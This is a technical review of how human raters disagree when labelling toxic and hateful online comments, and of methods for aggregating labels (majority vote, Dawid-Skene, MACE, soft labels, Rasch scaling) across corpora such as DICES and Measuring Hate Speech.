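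In two corpora, Measuring Hate Speech and POPQUORN, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from features of the text, such as the number of negative words. Some rater traits mattered only in combination with the text or with other traits. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, so an average over all raters would hide both patterns.

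For the 17,280-person survey, Maurer and colleagues ran the model on three samples. Only two rater characteristics had clear effects in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These attitudes predict ratings better than age or gender, but they don't do much to explain why raters differ. Someone who finds a comment toxic will often want it removed for that reason, so the researchers may have measured the same judgement twice.

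The results don't refute the survey's original odds ratios either, because the three samples cover only about 16% of the data and the method is designed to discard weak effects. Still, the results are a reason not to expect the same demographic differences in a new corpus. When Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 raters of a fourth corpus, D3CODE, into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both.

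Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead ask how much of the polarization in a set of ratings comes from particular groups. They measure polarization by looking for a second peak in the ratings. Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5. Four choose 1, three choose 5, and the other three choose 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The main peak is at 1, and the largest rise further along the scale is from one person at 4 to three at 5. Polarization is this rise divided by the height of the main peak, (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the ratings fell steadily on both sides of one peak, polarization would be 0.

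They then compare polarization within a group, such as women, with polarization in random groups of the same size. The result runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the group is no different from a random one. Most of the significant values for race and gender were small:

| Corpus | Rater group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | African American | −0.04 |
| DICES, 350 conversations | Asian | 0.07 |
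| DICES, 990 conversations | African American | 0.09 |
| DICES, 990 conversations | Men | 0.03 |
| 17,280-person survey | African American | 0.21 |
| 17,280-person survey | Transgender | 0.53 |

The value for transgender raters is based on only 31 ratings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarization, but the value for African American raters is negative in one part of DICES and positive in the other. The meaning of the sign is also unclear, because a group that is more divided than random groups gets a positive value under the published formula but a negative one according to the accompanying explanation.

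Some disagreement remains however the raters are grouped. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every possible group of three or more is still polarized. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found comments like this in two corpora with five or six raters per text, but not in DICES. With more than a hundred raters, as in DICES, you can usually find three who agree even if they have nothing else in common, so the absence of such comments doesn't show that real social groups explain all the disagreement there. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that measuring a group's contribution reasonably well takes about 20 raters per text, several times as many as most corpora have.

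*When Does Demographic Information Help?* reports that raters' demographic information improved predictions of their individual labels most when the test texts were contentious. Predictions got worse when the researchers shuffled the demographic data among raters, so the real traits must have carried some information.

### Disagreement over reclaimed words

A group's average can be a poor guide to its members, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns. Reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, are a good test of this. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 LGBTQIA+, Black and women raters and had them judge slurs aimed at their own communities. Between six and nine people labelled 100 texts for each slur. Alpha was low for every question,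 including these:

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Should a moderation system report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should it report the text if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Interviews suggested that family, culture and personal history influenced how people understood the words. Missing context also contributed to disagreement. One tweet said that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment", which one rater took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. Some texts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for cigarettes.

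Chance and colleagues deliberately gave the raters no training, and the questions were difficult, so part of the low agreement may come from the procedure. The alpha of −0.06 could also be partly an effect of prevalence. If nearly everyone wanted to report nearly every use of the n-word by an outsider, a few exceptions would bring alpha close to zero. Without outside raters for comparison, the study can't show whether members agree more with each other than outsiders do. The low agreement is still a problem for using three members of a group to represent "the community's view", because the label could depend on which three took part.

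### When raters agree on the wrong label

More raters make a majority label more stable, but not necessarily more valid. In DICES, the crowd's majority label differed from a safety expert's label for 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" for 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%. The crowd may have missed real risks, or the experts may have applied stricter rules than users would want, and agreement within the crowd can't show which.

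Sometimes there is outside evidence that raters share a misunderstanding. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined labels for tweets in African-American English (AAE). In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. In the Davidson corpus, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the Founta corpus, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive". These correlations alone don't prove that the labels are wrong. Davidson's team collected tweets by searching Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so its AAE tweets may not be typical of the dialect.

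An experiment provided stronger evidence. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two corpora and gave them to three separate sets of crowd workers. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each set rated each tweet. For the AAE tweets, the shares of "yes" answers were:

| Information about the author | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
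|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, with a kappa of 0.48. Many corpora in this field have similar agreement, yet information about the author's race reduced the share of "yes" answers by 12 percentage points. A researcher who had run only the first version would have seen ordinary agreement and no sign of a problem. The lowest figures aren't necessarily correct, because about 75% of the workers were white and some may have avoided calling a tweet offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced.

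Detectors can learn these labels and then score well against them. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Davidson corpus and tested it on other tweets from the same corpus:

| Dialect | Accuracy | Tweets not labelled offensive that it flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The high accuracy for AAE is possible because so few of those tweets lacked an "offensive" label. The classifier was wrong on only 5.7% of AAE tweets but wrongly flagged 46.3% of those without that label, so such tweets made up at most 0.057/0.463, or about 12%, of the AAE test set. If raters had mistaken harmless dialect for abuse, the same mistakes by the classifier would be counted as correct. Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier would seem to work better for AAE than for white-aligned English.

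## How are several raters' judgements turned into one label?

Suppose someone writes under an article on pension reform: "Clueless pensioners like you shouldn't get a vote. Someone will shut you up one day." Ten raters tick the labels they think apply:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 0.7 |
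| Insult | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.4 |
| Identity attack | – | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 0.4 |
| Threat | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – | 0.1 |

Most corpora would publish only a yes or no for each row, and the answer depends on the rule for combining the votes.

### Majority votes and other thresholds

| Rule | Toxic | Insult | Identity attack | Threat |
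|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of raters | yes | no | no | no |
| At least 30% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| At least one rater | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All raters | no | no | no | no |

Under a majority vote, the comment is labelled toxic but given no reason. All seven raters who called it toxic gave a reason, but neither of the two main reasons got more than four votes. Someone who saw only the majority labels might wrongly conclude that the schema lacks a category. The vote totals alone wouldn't show that all seven raters gave a reason, because the totals could be the same if four had ticked both reasons and three had ticked none.

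Majority voting is nevertheless very common. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists 48 that use it. Some competitions have tried other rules. *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings* (2024) describes a 2024 competition in which entrants had to predict each comment's label under a majority rule, an at-least-one rule and an all-raters rule, and also whether the raters had disagreed. The organisers of EXIST 2023, a competition on sexist tweets, calculated a separate threshold for each task, according to *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023).

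*Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) used the minority vote as the final label for 510 tweets with three raters each. This keeps a "sexist" label that only one rater gave. But taken literally, it means that if two of the three experts called a tweet sexist and one disagreed, the tweet counts as neither sexist nor anti-sexist.

A lower threshold makes most sense for rare and severe harms, because missing a real threat can be much worse than checking a harmless comment. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a veiled threat and a 2% chance of ticking "threat" by mistake on a harmless text. If the ten raters work independently, the outcomes are:

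| Votes needed | Veiled threats labelled | Harmless texts labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 2 of 10 | 85% | 1.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 10 | 5% | almost none |

A majority vote would miss nearly all of these threats. But if 10,000 texts contain only ten threats, the two-vote rule would label eight or nine of them as threats, along with about 160 harmless texts. That rule would work better for choosing texts to check again than for assigning final labels.

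The labels an at-least-one rule produces also depend on the number of raters per text. With three raters instead of ten, the share of harmless texts labelled as threats would fall from 18% to 6%. Threats would therefore seem more common in a corpus with more raters, even if the texts were the same.

### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts every rater equally, although some are far stricter than others. In the English part of EXIST 2024, the share of tweets that a rater called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%, according to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026). Raters agreed with the majority on 43.5% to 100% of their tweets. They worked in groups of six, and no two groups labelled the same tweets, so differences between the tweets may explain some of this variation.

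Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. They designed it for medical records. For a yes/no label, each rater has a hit rate (how often they say yes when the label applies) and a false alarm rate (how often they say yes when it doesn't). The estimation works like this:

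1. For every text, guess the probability that the label applies. The share of yes votes is a reasonable start.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the label's prevalence and each rater's two rates. For example, take a rater who said yes to texts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and no to one with 0.1. The hit rate is (0.9 + 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0.94, and the false alarm rate is (0.1 + 0.4) / (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9) = 0.36.
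3. Use the prevalence and rates to recalculate the probability for every text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then label a text "yes" if its probability is above 0.5.

Suppose the numbers settle at a prevalence of 20% for both insults and identity attacks. Raters 1 to 5 have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, while raters 6 to 10 do little better than guessing, with 0.6 and 0.4. In the pension example, four of the five accurate raters ticked "insult" and nobody else did. Step 3 multiplies the prevalence by the probability of each vote:

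- if it is an insult: 0.2 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.000168
- if it isn't: 0.8 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.0000056

The probability of an insult is therefore 0.000168 / (0.000168 + 0.0000056), or 97%. "Identity attack" also had four votes, but three came from the less accurate raters, and the same calculation gives it a probability of 0.7%. The comment is now labelled an insult but not an identity attack, although the votes were tied.

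A statistical model of raters' errors can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), two of three raters choose one category, but its estimated probability is only 0.11 because the other category is more common and the raters make mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter also show that a rater who gives the same mix of answers regardless of the text has no influence on the result. A consistently strict rater can still be informative because the model adjusts for the strictness.

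*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced a simpler model, MACE. It assumes that on each text a rater either gives the true answer or "spams", picking an answer without regard to the text. A rater's competence is the probability of not spamming. For a yes/no label, this equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, so raters 1 to 5 have a competence of 0.7 and raters 6 to 10 have 0.2.

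Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that experts had also answered. It matched the experts on 93%, 94% and 99% of items, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for a majority vote. Hovy and colleagues intended MACE to weight raters without removing any, but Yu and colleagues used it to delete answers until agreement was high enough.

Both models assume that every text has one true answer. *Beyond Consensus* explains that such models treat disagreement as noise around a hidden label. Suppose raters 6 to 8 are pensioners who recognise attacks on older people that the others overlook. If they are outnumbered across the corpus, either model will count their correct answers as false alarms and give their votes less weight.

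The Dawid and Skene model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known and that a rater's behaviour never changes (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). People with similar backgrounds may well misread the same texts, so the model will tend to be overconfident. The 97% for "insult" doesn't mean that 97% of people would see an insult, since six of the ten raters didn't. *Beyond Consensus* describes a newer model, NUTMEG, which estimates separate answers for different demographic groups but still assumes a single answer within each group.

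### Training on vote shares

A developer can train a detector on the soft label, such as 0.7 for toxicity, instead of a single answer. Wulczyn and colleagues tested this in 2017 with their Wikipedia comments, which had at least ten raters each. They trained two kinds of model, one using words and the other using short sequences of characters, on majority labels and then on vote shares. In the table, the area under the ROC curve measures how well a model predicts the majority label. The rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of the comments matches their ranking by vote share. Both are multiplied by 100.

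| Model | Area: majority labels | Area: vote shares | Rank correlation: majority labels | Rank correlation: vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.62 | 95.55 | 53.16 | 65.20 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.18 | 96.24 | 59.20 | 66.68 |
| Neural network, words | 95.25 | 96.15 | 56.11 | 66.33 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.90 | 96.59 | 58.77 | 68.17 |

Training on vote shares helped models predict vote shares, as expected, and also helped them predict the majority label. This is probably because a comment that six of ten raters call an attack tends to differ from one that all ten do, a difference majority labels don't record. The gains in area are small, and the scores come from the comments used to tune the models, so the smallest gain, 0.06, could easily be luck. The gains in rank correlation, between 7 and 12 points, are much more convincing.

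Vote shares are imprecise too. Wulczyn and colleagues took a separate set of comments with 20 raters each and used the average answer of some raters to predict the vote share among ten others. The rank correlation was 53.58 for one rater, 71.11 for ten raters and 66.02 for the model. Some of the difference between a detector's score and a soft label therefore comes from the choice of raters.

Later results with other methods are mixed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compared ways of combining labels for sentiment, emotion and hate speech in many languages. For hate speech, training on majority labels consistently did worse than the alternatives. The best method overall, which jointly learns the views of several groups of raters, came first in only 18 of 40 comparisons.

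### Scoring against shares and individual raters

A detector can also be tested against soft labels. One common measure for a yes/no label is the Manhattan distance,

distance = 2 × |s − p|,

where s is the share of raters who said yes and p is the detector's prediction. It adds the error on "yes" to the equal error on "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. Two detectors could give these predictions for the pension comment:

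| Dimension | Raters' share | Detector A | Distance | Detector B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Insult | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Identity attack | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Threat | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 0.1 | | 0.525 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both detectors match all four majority labels. Only the distance shows that B predicts near-unanimity where the raters were split.

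Other detectors predict each rater's answer, and testers count the share of wrong predictions. Suppose a detector predicts that raters 1 to 6 will call the comment toxic and the others won't. If it is wrong about raters 5, 7 and 8, its error rate is 0.3. A program that predicted "toxic" for everyone would be wrong about raters 5, 9 and 10, so it would have the same error rate. But the detector predicts that 0.6 of the raters will call the comment toxic, which is closer to the real share of 0.7 than the program's 1.0. The two measures can therefore rank detectors differently.

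Severity ratings need other measures, because an average can hide a split. On a scale from 0 to 4, ten raters who all choose 2 have the same average as five who choose 0 and five who choose 4. The opposition index from Zhang and Çöltekin's *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) separates these cases:

index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

Here "low", "middle" and "high" are the shares of ratings in each part of the scale. The index is 0 for the ten who agree and 1 for the two opposed camps.

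### The LeWiDi 2025 competition

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions on predicting how raters differ. The 2023 edition covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams predicted vote shares, individual raters' answers or both. None of the four datasets in the third edition is about toxicity, but the competition tested the methods more thoroughly than most studies of toxic text do.

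The table shows the results for individual raters. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which raters scored on numerical scales, the error is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the scale.

| Task | Raters in the dataset | Error if always giving the most frequent answer | Best system's error |
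|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference (whether one text follows from another) | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

Systems did best where the same four people had labelled nearly everything and explained their answers. On the irony dataset, which had yes/no labels from hundreds of crowd workers, only the winning team clearly beat always giving the most frequent answer. Most crowdsourced toxicity corpora are closer to the irony dataset, so predicting individual raters' views of toxicity may be similarly hard.

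The overall winner, Opt-ICL, used a language model that was given examples of each rater's earlier answers. These examples greatly improved its predictions, whereas raters' demographics made almost no difference. The three best teams also calculated their vote shares from predictions for individual raters. However, every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether these systems could predict the views of new people. A website's operators would need them to do that in order to predict how users would react.

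### Disagreement in Arabic sexism labels

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested similar methods on a topic closer to toxicity. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. The raters were unanimous on 65.9% of comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on three kinds of label. The table averages the results over both models and all three dialects:

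| Trained on | F1, averaged over "sexist" and "not sexist" | Distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.751 | 0.508 |
| Vote shares | 0.751 | 0.486 |
| Each rater's labels | 0.755 | 0.470 |

The kind of label had no clear effect on F1. The distance fell slightly on average, but the change was statistically clear in only five of 16 comparisons, and one of those five was an increase.

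Training on vote shares also involved a trade-off that the averages don't show. It usually brought predictions closer to the raters on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The same pattern would appear if the models simply made less extreme predictions everywhere. None of the models could reliably tell which comments were contested. The best area under the ROC curve was 0.672, compared with about 0.6 for a simple model based on word counts. Zhang and Çöltekin also found disagreement hard to predict from the text alone. Their best correlations between predicted and actual spread were 0.31 for toxicity, 0.39 for offensive language and 0.45 for hate speech.

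Disagreement also affects what counts as an error. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer language model given instructions and a few examples, and the models trained on majority labels were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. One of the three raters disagrees with the majority on every contested comment, so a randomly chosen rater would have an error rate of 33% on these comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 errors in which systems flagged derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist". In 14 of these cases, one rater had also called the comment sexist.

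Not all errors can be excused this way. GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly better than AraBERT on the combined test set, with an F1 of 0.799 against 0.771, but these scores don't show that the models tended to make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including many comments giving religious advice on modesty, most of which all three raters had considered acceptable. The Arabic models more often missed sexism without open insults, such as the statement that a wife's duty is obedience.

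Each comment has only three raters, so a single vote decides whether it counts as contested. The dataset also contains more sexism than YouTube normally does, because the team selected comments that a language model had flagged.

### Single decisions and careless answers

Moderators who have to keep or remove a comment can still use labels that preserve disagreement, because a threshold can be applied at the end. Wulczyn and colleagues trained their detector on vote shares, then classified every comment scoring above 0.425 as an attack. At that threshold, false alarms and misses were equally common, so the estimated prevalence of attacks was right. A site that wanted fewer false alarms could raise the threshold without collecting new labels. Vote shares can't be recovered from a corpus that contains only majority labels.

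Soft labels suit descriptive labelling better than prescriptive labelling. If raters applying a written policy split four to six over whether pensioners are a protected group, a soft label of 0.4 would only record that some of them had misunderstood the policy. Predicting each rater's labels separately requires many labels per person. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* could do this for only the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

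The more serious risk is that careless answers look like minority opinions. If raters 9 and 10 in the pension example answered "no" to everything without reading, the share who found the comment toxic should be 7 of 8, or 0.88, instead of 0.7. Careful people are inconsistent too. *Beyond Consensus* cites research in which raters changed their own answers about 25% of the time. The Arabic raters, by contrast, gave the same label to 93.4% of the comments they saw again and got at least 95% of the hidden test questions right. They still disagreed with each other on a third of the comments, so carelessness can't explain most of that disagreement.

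Removing raters because they disagree doesn't solve the problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE and two other filters on two datasets with known spammers, including the 350 DICES conversations. The filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. On DICES, the filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters, although 15% were spammers. On the other dataset, a survey of crowd workers, no filter classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone.

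Attention checks and response times are safer grounds for removal, because they don't depend on whether a rater agrees with the others. A team can also ask raters to explain individual answers. One of the LeWiDi datasets comes from a project in which four raters explained each of their labels and later judged whether every label and explanation was valid. This could help show whether rater 8's lone "threat" vote was a slip or a response to something in "Someone will shut you up one day" that the other nine missed. But the process is slow, and the project needed 7,732 of these extra judgements for just 500 texts.

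## Do the dimensions measure one thing or several?

A corpus with labels for toxicity, insult and identity attack may measure fewer than three distinct things. If raters call nearly every toxic comment an insult and nearly every insult toxic, the insult label adds almost no information to the toxicity label. Closely related labels can still be useful, because researchers can combine them into one scale. But counting a detector's good results on all three labels as three separate successes would then be misleading.

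### How much do labels overlap?

A conditional frequency is the share of comments with one label that also have another, and it can change greatly when the labels are swapped. Suppose a dataset has 100 toxic comments, and five of them are its only threats. All the threats are toxic, but only 5% of the toxic comments are threats, so the threat label still adds information.

In the survey for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, people who found a comment at least slightly toxic ticked every type of toxicity that applied:

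| Type | Share of slightly toxic comments | Share of extremely toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 76% | 89% |
| Profanity | 59% | 78% |
| Identity attack | 57% | 85% |
| Threat | 30% | 59% |

Summing each column gives an average of 3.1 of these four labels for an extremely toxic comment and 2.2 for a slightly toxic one. The types therefore seem to have something in common, perhaps just how bad the comment is. But they aren't interchangeable, since threats were about twice as common among extremely toxic comments as among slightly toxic ones, while insults were common in both groups. Only 3.3% of threats and 2.3% of insults were extremely toxic, so a comment's type is a poor guide to its severity.

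Some of this overlap may come from the raters rather than the comments. The same people rated a comment's toxicity and ticked the boxes for its type, and someone angered by a comment may tick several boxes without considering each one.

Definitions can also create overlap. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021) uses 5,958 YouTube comments labelled by people. A comment was obscene if it contained socially offensive words, and an insult if it used such language against someone. Taken literally, these definitions make every insult obscene too. The 4,126 toxic comments had 5,355 labels for type, an average of 1.3 each, which is well below the averages in the survey. Overlap evidently depends on the comments and the labelling procedure, so a figure from one corpus may not apply to another.

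It also matters whether people assigned the labels. Dacon, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, found strong correlations between toxicity, insult and identity attack in 9,930 Reddit comments. But Detoxify, the detector trained on Jigsaw's corpora, had assigned the labels, and people checked only a sample of 1,000. Detoxify gave "bisexuals are confused" scores of 0.98 for toxicity, 0.83 for identity attack and 0.67 for insult. The same network produces all three scores, so a word that wrongly raises one could easily raise the others. The correlations therefore describe Detoxify's behaviour, not how people use the labels.

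### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, tried to combine related labels into a single scale. They compare a yes/no label for hate speech to a weather forecast that offers only "hot" or "cold", and wanted a measure more like temperature. For this purpose they created the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes it in more detail. The corpus has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labelled by 11,143 crowd workers in the US.

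The team first proposed eight levels of speech about identity groups. The lowest two were counter-speech and support for a group, followed by neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They chose ten example comments for each level and wrote questions to distinguish the levels.

They estimated that less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. They started with 54 million comments and used two models, trained on a pilot set of 4,000 labelled comments, to predict which ones mentioned an identity group and how hateful they were. They then heavily oversampled comments that mentioned a group and seemed either supportive or hateful. Unlike teams that search for slurs, they gave every eligible comment some chance of selection, so that a detector couldn't succeed by learning the search terms. Hate speech is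 still much more common in the corpus than on the three websites, so researchers who want a realistic estimate have to reweight the comments.

Each worker received 26 comments, 20 new ones and six from the example set. The team assigned each new comment to four workers and mixed the assignments so that shared comments linked all the workers, directly or through others. Suppose worker A finds hate speech in three of 20 comments and worker B finds it in 12 of 20 different ones. B might be readier to call a comment hate speech or might have received more hateful comments. If A and B gave the same answers to the examples they shared, the second explanation is more likely. Without such links, nobody could tell whether raters differed in their standards or in the comments they received.

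The workers answered ten questions. The table lists each question with the difficulty that Kennedy and colleagues estimated, starting with the one on which a hateful answer is easiest to get. The last column gives the number of answer options before and after Sachdeva and colleagues merged some of them.

| Question | Difficulty | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment negative or positive? | −2.62 | 5 → 5 |
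| Is the comment respectful towards the group? | −2.26 | 5 → 5 |
| Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 | 5 → 4 |
| Is it insulting to the group? | −0.94 | 5 → 4 |
| Does it call the group inferior or superior? | −0.51 | 5 → 2 |
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 | 5 → 2 |
| Is it humiliating to the group? | 0.63 | 5 → 3 |
| Is it hate speech, under a given definition? | 0.86 | 3 → 2 |
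| Does it call for violence against the group? | 2.22 | 5 → 2 |
| Does it call for killing a large part of the group? | 3.11 | 5 → 2 |

The difficulties come from an earlier version of the scale, which seems to have kept more of the options. Its totals ran from 0 to 32, while the options in the last column allow a maximum total of 21.

Most of the questions are about "the group", so workers skipped them if they thought a comment mentioned no identity group. A threat against a neighbour over a parking space would therefore have no rating for violence. The scale measures hostility towards groups and can't replace a general measure of toxicity.

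### How the Rasch model works

Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers with a model that Georg Rasch developed for intelligence and school tests. In a test, the chance that a pupil answers correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In the corpus, the comment takes the pupil's place and its hatefulness takes the place of ability. A later extension adds the rater, as an exam board might do when examiners differ in strictness:

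log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = comment score − question difficulty − rater severity − step threshold

P(k) is the probability that the rater chooses answer k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the answer just below it, where higher answers are more hateful. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds between these two answers.

- The **comment score** is the comment's position on the hate speech scale.
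- **Question difficulty** is how hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to give the more hateful answers. It is higher for genocide than for insult.
- **Rater severity** is how much it takes to convince a rater. The name is confusing, because a rater with high severity applies hate speech labels *less* often.
- The **step threshold** is how hard it is to move up from one answer to the next, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". It can vary between questions, so the steps needn't be equally large.

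Take a yes/no question with a difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of 0, and a comment with a score of 1. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds of "yes" are

1 − 0.5 − (−0.5) − 0 = 1.

The odds are therefore e¹, or 2.72 to 1, and the probability is 2.72 / (1 + 2.72) = 73%. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log odds are 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0, so the probability is 50%. The same comment could easily get a majority of "yes" votes from raters like the first and a tie from raters like the second. The Rasch model can attribute this difference to the raters' severity and give the comment the same score either way.

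The chance of a "yes" depends as much on the question as on the rater. If severity and threshold were both 0, the comment would have a 53% chance of a "yes" on the hate speech question in the table, 23% on violence and 11% on genocide.

With more than two answers, the formula applies to each step from one answer to the next. Suppose the score minus the difficulty and severity is 1, the answers are "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", and the thresholds for the two steps are −1 and 1. Subtracting each threshold from 1 gives log odds of 2 for the step from "disagree" to "neutral" and 0 for the step from "neutral" to "agree". "Neutral" is therefore 7.4 times as likely as "disagree" and just as likely as "agree", so the probabilities are about 6%, 47% and 47%.

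Researchers know only the answers, so they use software to find the scores, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best explain all the answers together. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* suggests reading a score above 0.5 as hate speech, a score below −1 as counter-speech or support, and anything in between as neutral or ambiguous.

### Reliability, merged answers and removed raters

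Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comment scores, so an estimated 94% of the variation in scores reflects differences between comments and the remaining 6% is measurement error. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was below 0.5 for the original answers to every question. The scores can still be reliable because the model doesn't require raters to agree, as long as each one is consistently strict or lenient.

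The reliability of 0.94 also depends on which comments the team selected. It means that the variance of the comments' true scores is about 16 times the error variance. The team selected comments from the whole range of the scale, which made the true scores unusually spread out. If their standard deviation were half as large in another collection, with the same error, the reliability would be about 0.80.

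It may be too high even for this corpus, because one rater's ten answers aren't independent. Someone who misses a joke will probably misjudge the sentiment, the insult and the humiliation. Kennedy and colleagues expect that a model designed for dependent ratings would give a more accurate estimate.

They merged answer options because raters didn't use them consistently. People may be able to distinguish five degrees of sentiment, but the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" is unclear when the question is whether a comment calls for mass killing. Alpha rose on every question after the merging, especially for status, dehumanisation and violence. Agreement alone doesn't reveal this kind of problem. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models answered the same questions, and the thresholds for violence were out of order even though alpha was 0.758.

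Kennedy and colleagues also kept only 7,619 of the 11,143 raters, excluding the others for reasons such as working too fast, answering erratically, having an extreme severity or overlooking identity groups in most of the comments they rated. The public release applies slightly different rules and contains 39,565 comments by 7,912 raters. It has 135,556 sets of answers, or 3.4 per comment. Most comments have fewer, because hundreds of people rated each of the examples, which raises the average. An individual comment's score can therefore be quite uncertain even if the scores as a whole are reliable.

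A score built from ten answers still contains much more information than the answer to a single yes/no question. The share of raters who called a comment hate speech doesn't measure severity, and its correlation with the comment's score was only 0.60.

### Predicting the score

Kennedy and colleagues trained several language models of the time to predict the score from a comment's text. They compared them with Perspective API, whose output they rescaled to match the range of the scores:

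| Detector | Correlation with the score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, predicting the score directly | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| RoBERTa, predicting the ten answers first | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Perspective API, toxicity | 0.66 | 1.56 |
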